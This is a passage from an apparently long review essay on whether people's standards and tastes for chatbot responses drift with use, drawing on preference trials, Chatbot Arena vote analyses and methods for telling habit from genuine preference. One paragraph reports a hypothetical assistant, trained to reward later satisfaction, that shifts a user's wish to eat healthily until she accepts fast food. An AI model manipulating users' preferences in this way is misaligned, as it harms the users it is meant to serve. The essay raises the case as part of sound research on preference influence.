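The trials discussed so far varied the assistant's manner. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, so some people got the partner they had not chosen. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other used Claude Opus 4.6.

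Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The effect held for people who had wanted a person. But people rated AI support higher than human support only if they had chosen the AI. When a language model scored the AI's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ between the conversations people had chosen and the ones they hadn't. So people can rate similar responses differently depending on what they wanted beforehand.

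People made these choices right after the conversation, so the effect may not last. Shi and colleagues therefore analysed a 28-day trial, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic, and separately to text or one of two voices. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one answer.

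| Assigned topic | Chose AI at the start | Chose AI after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| No set topic | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Overall, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25% to 32%, and the share who would choose a person fell from 82% to 77%. A month of daily use made no difference to people who discussed only non-personal topics. This suggests that people changed their minds because they had talked to ChatGPT about their own lives, not simply because they had become familiar with it. Likewise, using a chatbot only for code might not change how a programmer rates its advice about a sore knee.

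The three groups already differed before the first conversation by more than random assignment would usually produce, perhaps because of chance or because of who stayed in the study. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 met the researchers' requirements, such as completing enough daily conversations. The analysis adjusts for each person's initial choice, but people who disliked the experience may have been more likely to drop out. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how attitudes would have changed without it.

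None of these choices involved comparing two responses, so someone who becomes more willing to confide in an AI may still judge its use of bullet points and hedging the same way as before.

### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer interval. Of the 1,500 people who scored chatbot responses for the original PRISM study in November 2023, 530 returned in September 2025. In that time, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. About three quarters used them more often than before.

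In 2023, each participant wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. When the researchers later showed each person their own statement, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Only one theme, a wish for personalised guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42% of people to 50%.

This stability may be partly an effect of the question, because people tend to agree with what they wrote themselves. Given the chance to edit their statement, 47% did. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, but the average edit was 121 characters, about one sentence in a text of two to five. And in the earlier analysis of PRISM, what people said they valued did not predict well which responses they rated highly. Someone could still want "clear and honest answers" after their idea of a clear answer had changed.

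The experiment tested people's judgments more directly by having participants compare four versions of a small Llama model in 2025, without knowing which was which. The four were the original model, the original with only a written description of the participant, a version trained on the pooled 2023 preferences, and a version also trained on the participant's own choices. For the first response, participants chose the version trained on their own choices 32% of the time, the pooled version 28%, the original 22% and the one with the description 18%.

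People's 2023 judgments therefore still helped predict what they liked in 2025. A preference for longer responses explains much of this. The trained models' first responses averaged about 355 characters, versus 306 for the original, and each extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled version lost much of its advantage. Length also had the largest effect on scores in 2023, when participants were likewise comparing short responses, so a preference for somewhat longer ones seems to have lasted through two years of growing chatbot use.

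The version trained on each person's own choices did only about 1.5 points out of 100 better than the pooled one. Individual tastes may have changed since 2023, or six or so conversations may have been too few to learn them from. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

PRISM-X can't measure whether participants' standards drifted, because they never re-rated the responses they had rated in 2023. They rated new responses from different models, on a form with different questions, in a single session of about 52 minutes, so a change in scores could come from the models as easily as from the people. The study also can't isolate the effect of regular use, since nearly everyone's use changed while chatbots were improving. The people who came back may also have been unusually interested in AI.

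### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

Outside the laboratory, the clearest sign of attachment to an assistant's style came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. It retired the model on 13 February 2026 amid more protests, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes partly to the newer model's colder personality.

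Some users wrote about GPT-4o as they might about a friend. In a Japanese comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one user described crying all morning over a lost bond. This resembles the separation distress in the month-long trial, which rose most sharply when people were about to lose their assistant. It also fits the idea that people come to prefer a familiar voice.

But protests are weak evidence about raters in general, mainly because users who liked GPT-5 better, or didn't notice the change, had little reason to post. OpenAI said that by early 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people missed it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes.

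*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of the protesters' posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). Other users complained that the switch had wasted the a lot of time they had spent learning the model's quirks and building their work around its outputs. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share discussed OpenAI's conduct and whether users could trust it.

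Even the attached users may have been reacting to a real loss of quality. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in substance as well as voice, and some commenters complained about its reasoning. People may also resent having something taken away without notice, whatever they think of the replacement. To show that familiarity changed these users' judgment, a study would need to have them compare unlabeled responses from both models and check whether they preferred GPT-4o's more often than people who had never used it.

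### The conventions these trials didn't vary

The long trials varied warmth, agreement, topic, memory and voice. None assigned people to weeks of bulleted or plain responses, to more or less hedging, or to different wordings of a refusal. No published trial seems to have done this for formatting or hedging. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their assistants the same formatting instructions so that any difference would come from agreement alone.

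Findings about warmth may not apply to the other conventions, because people may respond differently to each. Even in a short test, the effect of warmth can depend on the task. In a small pilot for a physical activity coach, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) found that people enjoyed the version without empathy more.

In PRISM-X, a language model scored how clearly each response took a position instead of hedging. This score had no effect on people's ratings once length and other traits were held equal. But all the ratings came from one session, so they show only how people, most of whom had become regular users, felt about hedging at that time.

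A trial of formatting would be fairly easy to run, because software can format the same response as a list or as paragraphs. Refusals would be harder to study, because participants would have to keep making requests that the assistant declines, and those most annoyed by the wording might drop out.

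## Did Chatbot Arena voters become harder to please?

Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes to test whether people judge the same models more harshly over time. The votes cover a much longer period than the trials that assigned people an assistant, which lasted about a month, and many of the models never changed. They found a large and steady rise in rejections, which is the best evidence so far that raters' standards drift. The votes are much weaker evidence of why standards drifted, or of whether tastes in style changed too.

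### Comparing each pair of models with itself

LMSYS, the research organisation that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, published a log of the site's votes. Each entry gives the two models, the vote, the time, the language and length of the prompt, and labels for the kind of task, but not the text of the prompt or responses. Chen and colleagues used votes from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024, starting two days after the site added its "both are bad" button.

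Developers often replace the model behind a familiar name, so the researchers dropped 23 of the 129 models in the log because their names could later point to a newer model. They counted the other 106 as frozen. Of these, 33 were dated versions such as gpt-4-0613, which developers publish as fixed, and 73 were open models that anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models. Voters saw the models' names only after voting, so they couldn't mark a model down for being old unless they recognised its style.

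Chatbot Arena voters became harder to please, but the models improved too, so the overall rejection rate barely changed. Voters rejected both responses in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though an average model from August 2024 should score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win.

The overall rejection rate can stay almost the same even when voters become harsher on both weak and strong pairs. Suppose that half the votes in one month are on weak pairs, which voters reject 25% of the time, and half are on strong pairs, which they reject 10% of the time. The overall rate is 17.5%. A year later, voters reject the same weak pairs 30% of the time and the same strong pairs 16% of the time, but 90% of votes are now on strong pairs, so the overall rate is 17.4%.

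Chen and colleagues therefore compared each pair only with itself. In their formula, the chance of a "both are bad" vote is

α(pair) + β × months since May 2023

where α is a separate baseline for each pair and β is the monthly change. Because each pair has its own baseline, a pair of poor models can't raise β just by being poor. If voters reject a pair 12% of the time in January and 15% in March, that pair suggests a β of 1.5 percentage points a month. A pair that appeared for only a few days adds almost nothing. The final β is an average across pairs, and pairs with more votes over a longer time count for more.

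### When neither response is good enough

The researchers interpret the votes with a simple threshold model. A voter perceives the two responses as having qualities q(A) and q(B), and has an acceptance threshold r. The voter rejects both if the better one falls below the threshold, that is, if

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

and otherwise picks the better one. The formula leaves out ties.

Suppose two responses seem to a voter to have qualities of 4 and 6. If the voter's threshold is 5, they pick the second response. If the threshold rises to 7, they click "both are bad", although the second response still seems better.

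Rejections can also rise because voters read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers the perceived quality q. Or the responses themselves may get worse, because people ask harder questions or the site runs the model with different settings. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier if their threshold rises or they read more closely, and ran many checks to see whether worse responses could explain the votes instead.

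### More rejections, same winners

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, plus or minus about 0.35. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, it rose by 1.91 points a month.

The exact rate is less certain than the direction. At 1.71 points a month, the share would have risen by about 26 points between May 2023 and August 2024. But when each month was estimated separately, the share for the same pairs rose by only 17.8 points, or about 1.2 points a month. The two methods weight the votes differently. Most pairs were also on the site only briefly, and half the votes were on pairs that people judged for 2.1 months or less. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the share rose by 1.10 points a month.

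Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes both between May and October 2023 and between February and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Two of these pairs set gpt-4-0613 against other leading models of 2023, and others compared small open models. If each pair were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all fourteen would rise about once in 16,000 tries. That figure overstates the evidence because anything that affected the whole site would have moved the pairs together.

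The threshold model can express this rise in standard deviations of perceived quality. If the perceived quality of the better response follows a bell curve, and voters reject that response when it falls below a threshold, a 15.5% rejection rate puts the threshold 1.02 standard deviations below the average. A 23.3% rate puts it 0.73 below. If perceived quality did not change, the threshold rose by about 0.29 standard deviations. An equal fall in perceived quality, with the threshold unchanged, would produce the same votes.

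The extra rejections replaced votes that picked a winner, which fell by 1.62 points a month, while ties barely changed. When voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend in 2024. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, the share could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

The stronger model's share of wins can change when voters become stricter. Suppose it wins 67 of 100 votes, and voters then become stricter and reject both responses in ten of those cases. If those ten votes had been evenly split, the stronger model keeps 62 wins out of 90, or 69%. Its share stays at 67% only if it had won the same proportion of the lost votes. Chen and colleagues therefore base their prediction that the share will stay flat on older research, which found that people are more consistent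 when they compare two things directly than when they judge one against a remembered standard.

The share was less steady in 2023. In the first months it fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below. The early fall may mean little, because there were few votes and few models at first. But the evidence that voters' choices between models held steady comes from 2024, so it doesn't cover that fall.

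### Regular voters and newcomers

The rise could have come from a change in who voted, if enthusiasts voted in 2023 and sceptics arrived later. Chen and colleagues tested this by following individual voters, identified by a scrambled code based on their network address. They found 24,508 addresses with votes at least a month apart, which accounted for only 6% of all addresses but 29% of the votes. On average, votes from the same address became harsher by 1.90 points a month.

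In the strictest test, which used addresses that had judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. Only 11,642 votes qualified, so the margin of error is about 1.3 points either way, but the rise is clearly above zero.

Newcomers also became harsher. Among first recorded votes from each address, the researchers found that "both are bad" became 1.25 percentage points more common with each later month of arrival. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 percentage points more likely to reject the same pair than a newcomer in May 2023.

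This result bears most directly on habitual use. People whose first vote was stricter must have had that standard before they voted on Chatbot Arena. They may have used ChatGPT every day at home, read about better models in the news, or been a different sort of person from those who had tried the site a year earlier.

However, a network address does not always correspond to one person, so the two tests separate old voters from new ones imperfectly. Students at a university may share an address, and votes from it can become harsher because different students are casting them. Someone who votes at home and then on a phone may have two addresses, so a regular visitor can look like a newcomer. If regular visitors were becoming stricter, some of that change would then appear among supposed newcomers.

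Practice at voting seems to account for part of the change. In any given month, people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both responses than people with fewer. Adjusting for the number of earlier votes reduced the estimated rise within each address from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month, or by about a fifth. People who vote many times may also be more critical to begin with.

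The researchers also tested whether a strong response makes the next one look worse. Because the site chooses which models voters see, they could compare votes that followed strong models with votes that followed weaker ones. Seeing a stronger model did not make the next vote harsher, and in comparisons within the same address it made the next vote very slightly milder. This fits a reference point that builds up slowly, like Helson's adaptation level, better than one that voters reset every few minutes. But the test covered only the effect of the previous vote, so a long session with good models could still have an effect.

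Better models didn't have a consistent effect either. Rejections of frozen pairs fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, then rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared in May. The largest jump, 8.7 points, came on 7 August 2024, when a newer GPT-4o appeared. Traffic to the site also surged that day, so the jump may reflect a different mix of voters. Without that last week, the main estimate falls from 1.71 to 1.56 points a month.

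### Harder prompts, altered models and a redesigned page

If something other than the voters caused the rise, adjusting for that cause or leaving out the affected votes should make the rise shrink or disappear. The table shows the main checks. Its last column shows the monthly rise divided by the average share of rejections for the same votes.

| Votes or adjustment | Rise per month (points) | Average share "both are bad" | Rise relative to average |
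|---|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 17.1% | 10% |
| Adjusted for language, code, maths and difficulty of prompts | 1.63 | 17.1% | 10% |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 | 14.7% | 9% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 | 13.0% | 11% |
| Open models only | 2.12 | 23.2% | 9% |
| Models whose response length was stable | 1.16 | 11.9% | 10% |
| Adjusted for major changes to the voting page | 2.61 | 17.1% | 15% |
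| Adjusted for every change to the voting page | 1.03 | 17.1% | 6% |

The choice of prompts or models changes the rise in points quite a lot but hardly affects the last column. Voters rejected strong models less often to begin with, so the same change in standards adds fewer points for those models. The smaller rises for easy prompts and stable models are therefore weak evidence that harder prompts or altered models caused part of the rise.

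The check on prompts could be unreliable if the way prompts were labelled changed over time. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from 2025, reports a fall in prompts about following instructions, mainly because the site had switched to a different labelling model. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem because LMSYS had one model label every prompt by the same written criteria.

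The labels are coarse. Together with the prompt's length and the number of exchanges, they explain only about 2% of the variation in votes. The researchers calculated that unrecorded features of prompts would have to be 36 times as important as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. That figure assumes a perfect description of the prompts would explain only about 2.6% of the variation. If a perfect description could explain 10%, and the unrecorded features mattered as much as the recorded ones, the estimated rise would fall to 0.98 points a month. If it could explain 23%, the estimated rise would vanish. 23% seems unlikely because a single vote depends on so much besides the prompt, but nobody knows the right figure.

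The labels also don't show whether a question concerns recent events. A frozen model learns nothing after its training ends, so questions about the news or the latest software become harder for it every month. People could therefore reject its responses more often without becoming stricter. Limiting the analysis to easy English prompts doesn't remove such questions, since "Who won the election?" is both easy and English. Leaving out responses marked as refusals in the log also makes little difference, and the rise is then 1.60 points a month. That may remove cases where the model admits it doesn't know, but not confident answers that are out of date.

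Prompts that many people submitted, such as popular riddles, would help here because they don't go out of date. For these prompts, the rise was 1.61 points a month, close to the main estimate. But there were so few votes that the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 3.5.

A frozen model can also behave differently if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its responses. The researchers checked the logged response lengths of 40 models for changes, and only eight had stable lengths. The responses of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, grew by 5.9% a month, while those of Claude 3 Opus shrank by 3.2%. Different prompts could have caused some of this, and the rise in rejections was similar for the eight stable models after accounting for their lower starting point. But checking length would miss a change that made responses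 worse without making them longer or shorter.

The check on the voting page leaves the most doubt about the size of the rise. The page's code changed 56 times during the period, and eleven of those changes were large. The remaining rise was 2.61 points a month when the researchers allowed rejections to jump at each large change, and 1.03 when they allowed a jump at all 56. Rejections moved by an average of 1.6 points around the large changes, no more than around the comparison dates. Changes to the page don't seem to have created the trend, but the researchers know only when programmers changed the code, and visitors may have seen the new page at a different time.

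### Using other models to correct for the drift

If votes on all frozen models drifted together, the change for other models could be used to correct the votes on any one of them. Chen and colleagues tried this on the eighteen models with the most votes over at least four months. For each model, they measured the monthly change in rejections on pairs that did not include it and subtracted that change from the model's own results.

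Suppose voters reject 12% of a model's pairs in March and 18% in June, while the rejection rate for all other pairs rises by 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points gives a corrected June rate of 13%, so only one point of the apparent decline is specific to this model.

Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen models, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. Tracked separately, almost all the models would have seemed to be getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

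The result makes it unlikely that separate faults in many individual models caused the trend. It doesn't prove that voters caused it, because the correction removes the effect of anything that changes for all models at once, such as people asking more questions about recent events. Frozen models also receive new prompts each month, so they are a looser check than anchor items, whose text never changes.

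### A higher threshold or a closer reading

Even if voters did change, their votes can't show whether they wanted more or noticed more, as with the two responses about the knee. This difference matters to developers because voters who notice more have become better at finding real faults, while those who want more have raised their standards for the same response.

The log also doesn't record whether voters used chatbots elsewhere. Outside use probably grew, since three quarters of the people Kirk and colleagues contacted again in 2025 used chatbots more than in 2023, and only 4% used them less. But news coverage and advertising also increased over the same months, and the available models improved. The average strength of the models on Chatbot Arena rose almost linearly with time, so the researchers could not separate its effect from the effects of other things that were rising. To link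 stricter votes to habit, they would need to know which voters used chatbots every day.

The voters were also volunteers, so they may follow new AI models more closely than most chatbot users, and their standards may have risen faster as a result. Paid raters work from written instructions, which could keep their standards steadier or change them whenever the instructions change.

More recent votes suggest that response quality has risen relative to voters' expectations. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed two sets of Arena votes that include the conversation text. For English prompts, voters rejected both responses 18.8% of the time in June–August 2024 and 11.4% of the time in April–July 2025. On the bell curve used earlier, this means that the better response rose by about 0.32 standard deviations relative to the threshold.

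This doesn't show that voters became easier to please, because the models were different and much better. Voters' standards may have kept rising, but more slowly than the models' quality. The site had also changed in May 2025, when it launched a page where people could continue the conversation after voting, with the winning response passed to the next two models. Someone who wants to continue from a response may be less willing to reject it.

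### Bullets, hedges and the flat share

None of these results shows that voters came to favour bullets, hedges or any other convention. Chen and colleagues measured how often the stronger model won. They didn't have the text of the responses, so they couldn't measure how often the more heavily formatted one won. Voters' tastes could therefore have changed considerably in 2024, even though the result for that year was flat.

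Suppose the stronger model uses more bullets than the weaker one in half of all comparisons and fewer in the other half. At first voters don't care about bullets, so w is 0 and the stronger model wins 66.5% of the time in both halves. Then w rises to 0.3, which gives the response with more bullets 35% higher odds of winning. The stronger model now wins 72.8% of comparisons when it has more bullets and 59.5% when it has fewer. Its overall win rate falls by 0.3 points, to 66.2%, which is far too small a change for the researchers to detect. Yet the change in w is larger than the effect of an ordinary difference in bold type on Compar:IA.

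The rise in "both are bad" votes could also come from a change in taste. If voters grew tired of a convention that most assistants share, such as a cheerful opening, both responses would seem worse and voters would reject both more often, but their choice between the two would stay the same. A higher threshold would leave the same pattern in the log.

The opposite change in taste could also produce more rejections, because voters used to heavy formatting might find the plainer responses of older models inadequate. Formatting can change quickly. In Caoui's data, the average response went from 6 bold phrases and 5 bullets in the summer of 2024 to 18 bold phrases and more than 14 bullets about a year later. If newer models were already formatting more heavily during the period that Chen and colleagues studied, a growing taste for formatting could have made frozen models look worse each month.

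Very little published work lets the weight on formatting vary by date, which researchers would need to do to answer this question. LMArena tracked its style control weights over time and described them as fairly stable. If that description covers the same votes as the rest of its analysis, from 17 April to 25 July 2025, it spans only about three months, and a taste that took a year to form would barely change in that time. The weights also describe all voters together, so they could stay level if newcomers offset a change in regular voters' preferences.

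Caoui let the weight on each feature vary between users and between kinds of prompt, but not over time. Users gave bold type a small positive weight on average (0.10), but the standard deviation between users was 0.68. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 44% of users prefer less bold type. Some users could come to like bold type while others tire of it, with little change in the average.

Caoui's model also has an acceptance threshold, which he assumes has the same average in both periods. If voters were stricter in 2025, the model would underestimate how good the 2025 chatbots were. Caoui says his results hold when the threshold changes over time, but the appendix meant to show this is empty in his preliminary draft.

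Both datasets he used are public and include the full text, so someone could estimate the weight on bullets separately for 2024 and 2025. A difference would still be hard to interpret. The 2025 data identify people only within a single session, so nobody could check whether the same voters had changed. Responses had also become so much longer and more heavily formatted that an extra bullet might no longer mean the same thing.

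## How can a habit be told apart from a genuine preference?

Suppose an analysis of both sets of Arena votes found that voters gave bullet points more weight in 2025 than in 2024. Developers would want to know whether to follow the new taste or correct for it. A taste that someone picked up from a chatbot can still be a genuine preference, because people learn nearly all their tastes, including a liking for coffee or string quartets.

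### Learning a taste or learning a skill

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that experience changes people's skills and leaves their tastes alone. Their main example is music. In their account, people don't want hours of listening for their own sake. They want appreciation, M, which they produce from listening time t and a stock of skill S:

M = f(t, S)

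Past listening adds to S, so each hour of listening yields more appreciation than it used to. Someone who listens to good music more and more may therefore want the same thing they always wanted and have become better at getting it.

The same reasoning applies to the two responses about the knee. Suppose a newcomer to chatbots needs 40 seconds to get the advice from either the list or the paragraphs. After a year of daily chatbot use, they need only 25 seconds for the list but still need 40 for the paragraphs. They now pick the list, so w has risen, but they still only want to know what to do about the knee.

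Stigler and Becker also described a harmful version, in which past heroin use lowers a person's capacity for euphoria. Each dose then produces less of it, and the person may take more while enjoying it less. Praise from an assistant could work this way if each compliment lifts the mood less than the last. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking assistants, some people wanted the assistant more while liking it less.

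Stigler and Becker's account is weak because it can explain almost any change. They conceded that their thesis can't be proved directly, and an economist can always attribute a new choice to some unmeasured skill. A growing preference for lists could plausibly come from learning to read them faster. It is much harder to name a skill that would make a cheerful opening more valuable.

### Four tests and a hard case for each

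A preference might count as genuine if it survives reflection. We could tell a rater that daily chatbot use may have shaped their liking for lists and ask whether they stand by it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hard case for this test. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. Its training rewards her later satisfaction, so the assistant instead soothes her worries about health until she is content with fast food. If we asked her to reflect, she would endorse the result, although it would have horrified her at the start. People reflect using their current standards, which the assistant may have changed.

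Surviving a break from exposure seems to be an unreliable sign that a preference is genuine. A former smoker can crave cigarettes years after quitting, and someone who stops reading Spanish for a decade may stop enjoying Spanish novels, yet most people would call the enjoyment the more genuine preference.

The third test is whether raters prefer the responses that serve them better. If raters pick lists and also understand the advice better from lists, there is little to worry about. The hard case is a preference that makes no difference to the outcome. A reader may love one typeface and follow advice equally well in another. This test would discount that preference, although it is harmless and entirely the reader's own.

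Finally, a preference might be genuine if the person formed it with alternatives available. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster uses the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people have adjusted to what they can get, and asks why satisfying them should be the measure of a good social choice. Someone whose assistant answers only in lists might similarly decide that paragraphs are a poor way to give advice. Most assistants will write paragraphs on request, but a user who has never thought to ask has seen only lists.

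Preferences like reading direction are the hard case. English readers never chose to prefer text that runs from left to right, but it would be silly to correct for this. The fox who can't reach the grapes is a worse case, partly because he wrongly decides they are sour. If he had simply stopped wanting them, he would have made no mistake. A rater who comes to believe that bulleted responses are more accurate may be making the fox's mistake, while a rater who just enjoys bullets is not.

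Carroll and colleagues explain mathematically why no test settles the matter. They give each state of mind a person could reach its own reward function, and call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no single way of behaving is best by all of these functions. Suppose a user rates paragraphs one point above lists before daily use, and lists one point above paragraphs afterwards. Always writing paragraphs is best by the earlier standard, and always writing lists is best by the later one. Judging by the starting taste would hold the user to it permanently, while judging by the taste of the moment would reward an assistant for making users easier to please. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing and found that each either allows influence that people might not want or is so cautious that the assistant often does best by doing nothing.

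They also point out that the same mathematics can describe an influence that seems welcome. A pupil who learns to enjoy reading also acquires a new taste. So a record of choices, however long, cannot show by itself whether a new taste is a corruption or an education.

Experiments can still answer the narrower questions of whether exposure caused a preference and whether following it helps people. The second question matters more to a developer, because people use assistants to get help. A preference for lists that comes entirely from habit is still worth following if it helps people understand the advice they get, but even a sincere preference isn't if it leads people to choose responses they understand less well.

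### Changing what people see

The clearest way to learn whether exposure to a style causes a preference for it is to randomly assign people to assistants with different styles, then have everyone judge the same saved pairs of responses so that the groups can be compared. The trial of relationship-seeking assistants assigned people at random, but participants rated only their own assistant, not shared pairs of responses.

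This design identifies the effect of a particular amount of a particular style, but not why the style had that effect, since practice and mere exposure would both increase the weight raters give to lists. The groups may also come to differ in more than style. If the list assistant handles recipes well and letters badly, its users may start asking for more recipes, and they could acquire a taste for lists because of the recipes.

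A break from chatbot use separates temporary changes, such as boredom, from lasting ones. But if raters like lists less after a break, they may have lost practice at skimming them, or their idea of a normal response may have drifted back towards ordinary prose. Researchers also have to choose at random who takes the break, because people who volunteer to give up their chatbot probably care less about it. Complete breaks are now hard to arrange, since text from language models turns up in search results and email.

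Raters with little chatbot experience offer another comparison. If newcomers recruited in different years give lists the same weight while daily users give them more weight over time, outside changes such as fashions in web design become a less likely explanation. However, newcomers gain experience during the study, since a session of 60 comparisons shows them 120 responses. Their first few judgments are the useful ones, so a researcher needs many newcomers making few judgments each.

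### Changing the style and nothing else

All these designs depend on pairs of responses that differ only in the convention. Software that turns paragraphs into bullets seldom changes only the layout. It often drops words such as "because", "unless" and "only then", so a rater who prefers the paragraphs may be responding to the reasons and conditions missing from the list.

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem with length. Lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to three levels of quality. They picked the better document 67% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so they could have been rewarding either quality or length. The researchers then reversed the lengths. For example, if the best document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, they had the model write a new weaker document of about 1,300 words.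 Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 judgments, each on a pair they had seen before but with the weaker document replaced.

The best document had won 70.3% of these comparisons when it was longer. It won 43.7% when it was shorter. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage with a simple model in which quality adds Q points to the win rate, and length adds L points or takes them away:

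50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the best document's advantage over a coin toss was associated with length. This estimate is rough because there were only twelve lawyers, and quality's share could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

Yang and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate length, but they say it can't separate bias from substance. A longer document may contain more useful analysis, and the rewritten documents may have improved in other ways as they got longer. The result therefore doesn't show that two thirds of the lawyers' judgment was bias.

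Researchers can reduce this problem for bullets by writing half the original responses as lists and converting them to paragraphs, and doing the reverse for the other half. If conversion always loses something, it will affect both layouts equally. A separate group could check that each pair makes the same claims, and the researchers would discard the pairs that fail.

The way a response appears on screen matters too. In March 2026, the operators of Compar:IA, the French site where visitors compare two models, began saving responses to repeated prompts in order to cut costs. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had already answered, the site chose at random between replaying a saved response and having the model write a new one, which the visitor watched appear. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new response.

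*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared decisive votes on 265 texts that were shown in two ways, first appearing gradually and later replayed from a saved copy that filled the screen at once. The same text won 57% of those votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it was replayed. Visitors also called replays less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect than the responses they were paired with. The saved texts had little time to go out of date, since the typical replay came less than an hour after the original. Visitors had asked mostly short, common questions, such as the capital of France, but the penalty for replays was larger for long responses than for short ones.

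A study of drifting standards that compares saved responses with live ones would therefore find a large preference for the live ones even if nobody's standards had changed. Both responses in a saved pair have to appear at the same pace, and in the same way at every session. Slower text did not get more votes in the streaming study, so the exact pace probably matters less than whether people see the text appear gradually.

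The visitors' explanations are also a reason to be cautious about the test of reflection. They objected to the content of a text whose words were the same. A rater who explains a taste for bullets by calling the bulleted response "more complete" may be making the same sincere mistake.

### Measuring what the response did for people

Researchers can measure comprehension and task success separately from a rater's opinion of a response. They can time how long someone takes to find out from the advice about the knee when to see a physiotherapist, or take the advice away after the person has read it and ask them. If people choose lists but do no better with them, the choice needs some other explanation.

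Even when people perform better with lists, their preference may still be a habit, because the skill may come from exposure. A daily chatbot user who reads lists quickly might have become just as quick with paragraphs after a year of reading those. Researchers can check this only by giving some people the same amount of practice with paragraphs. If each group does best with the layout it practised, both layouts work, and there is no reason to call either preference better.

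Quick tests also miss what happens when people act on a response. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away and again after a related email arrives. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed for 40 of the conversations and fell for 32 of them. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after consulting several papers.

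The study's sample is tiny, more than two thirds of the conversations were about homework, and the drop in trust was the only statistically significant change, and only narrowly so. But the study shows that the rating that best reflects how well a response served someone may come days later. A changed judgment of the same response also doesn't always mean that the rater's standard has drifted. The participant who learned about the policy kept the same standard but had new information.

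The repeated survey questions also changed people. One participant said they made her more aware of how often the chatbot agreed with her, and she became more critical of it. Any study that follows raters over time therefore needs a group that answers the same questions without being assigned the assistant.

### Borrowing from exams, surveys and hospitals

Other fields have had to separate changes in people's standards from changes in the things they judge. If average marks for an exam's essay question rise, pupils may be writing better or markers may have become more lenient. To tell which, the US National Assessment of Educational Progress has its current markers re-mark a sample of essays from earlier years. If last cycle's markers gave those essays an average of 3.4 out of 6 and this cycle's give them 3.1, the markers have become stricter by 0.3 points, and the testers can allow for that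 when comparing the two cohorts.

A developer could do the same with anchor items, a few hundred saved responses and pairs that are mixed unannounced into raters' normal work and repeated every few months. Scores on single anchors would show changes in the acceptance threshold, and choices between paired anchors would show changes in w. Anchors are a tighter check than the frozen models in the Arena correction because their text never changes.

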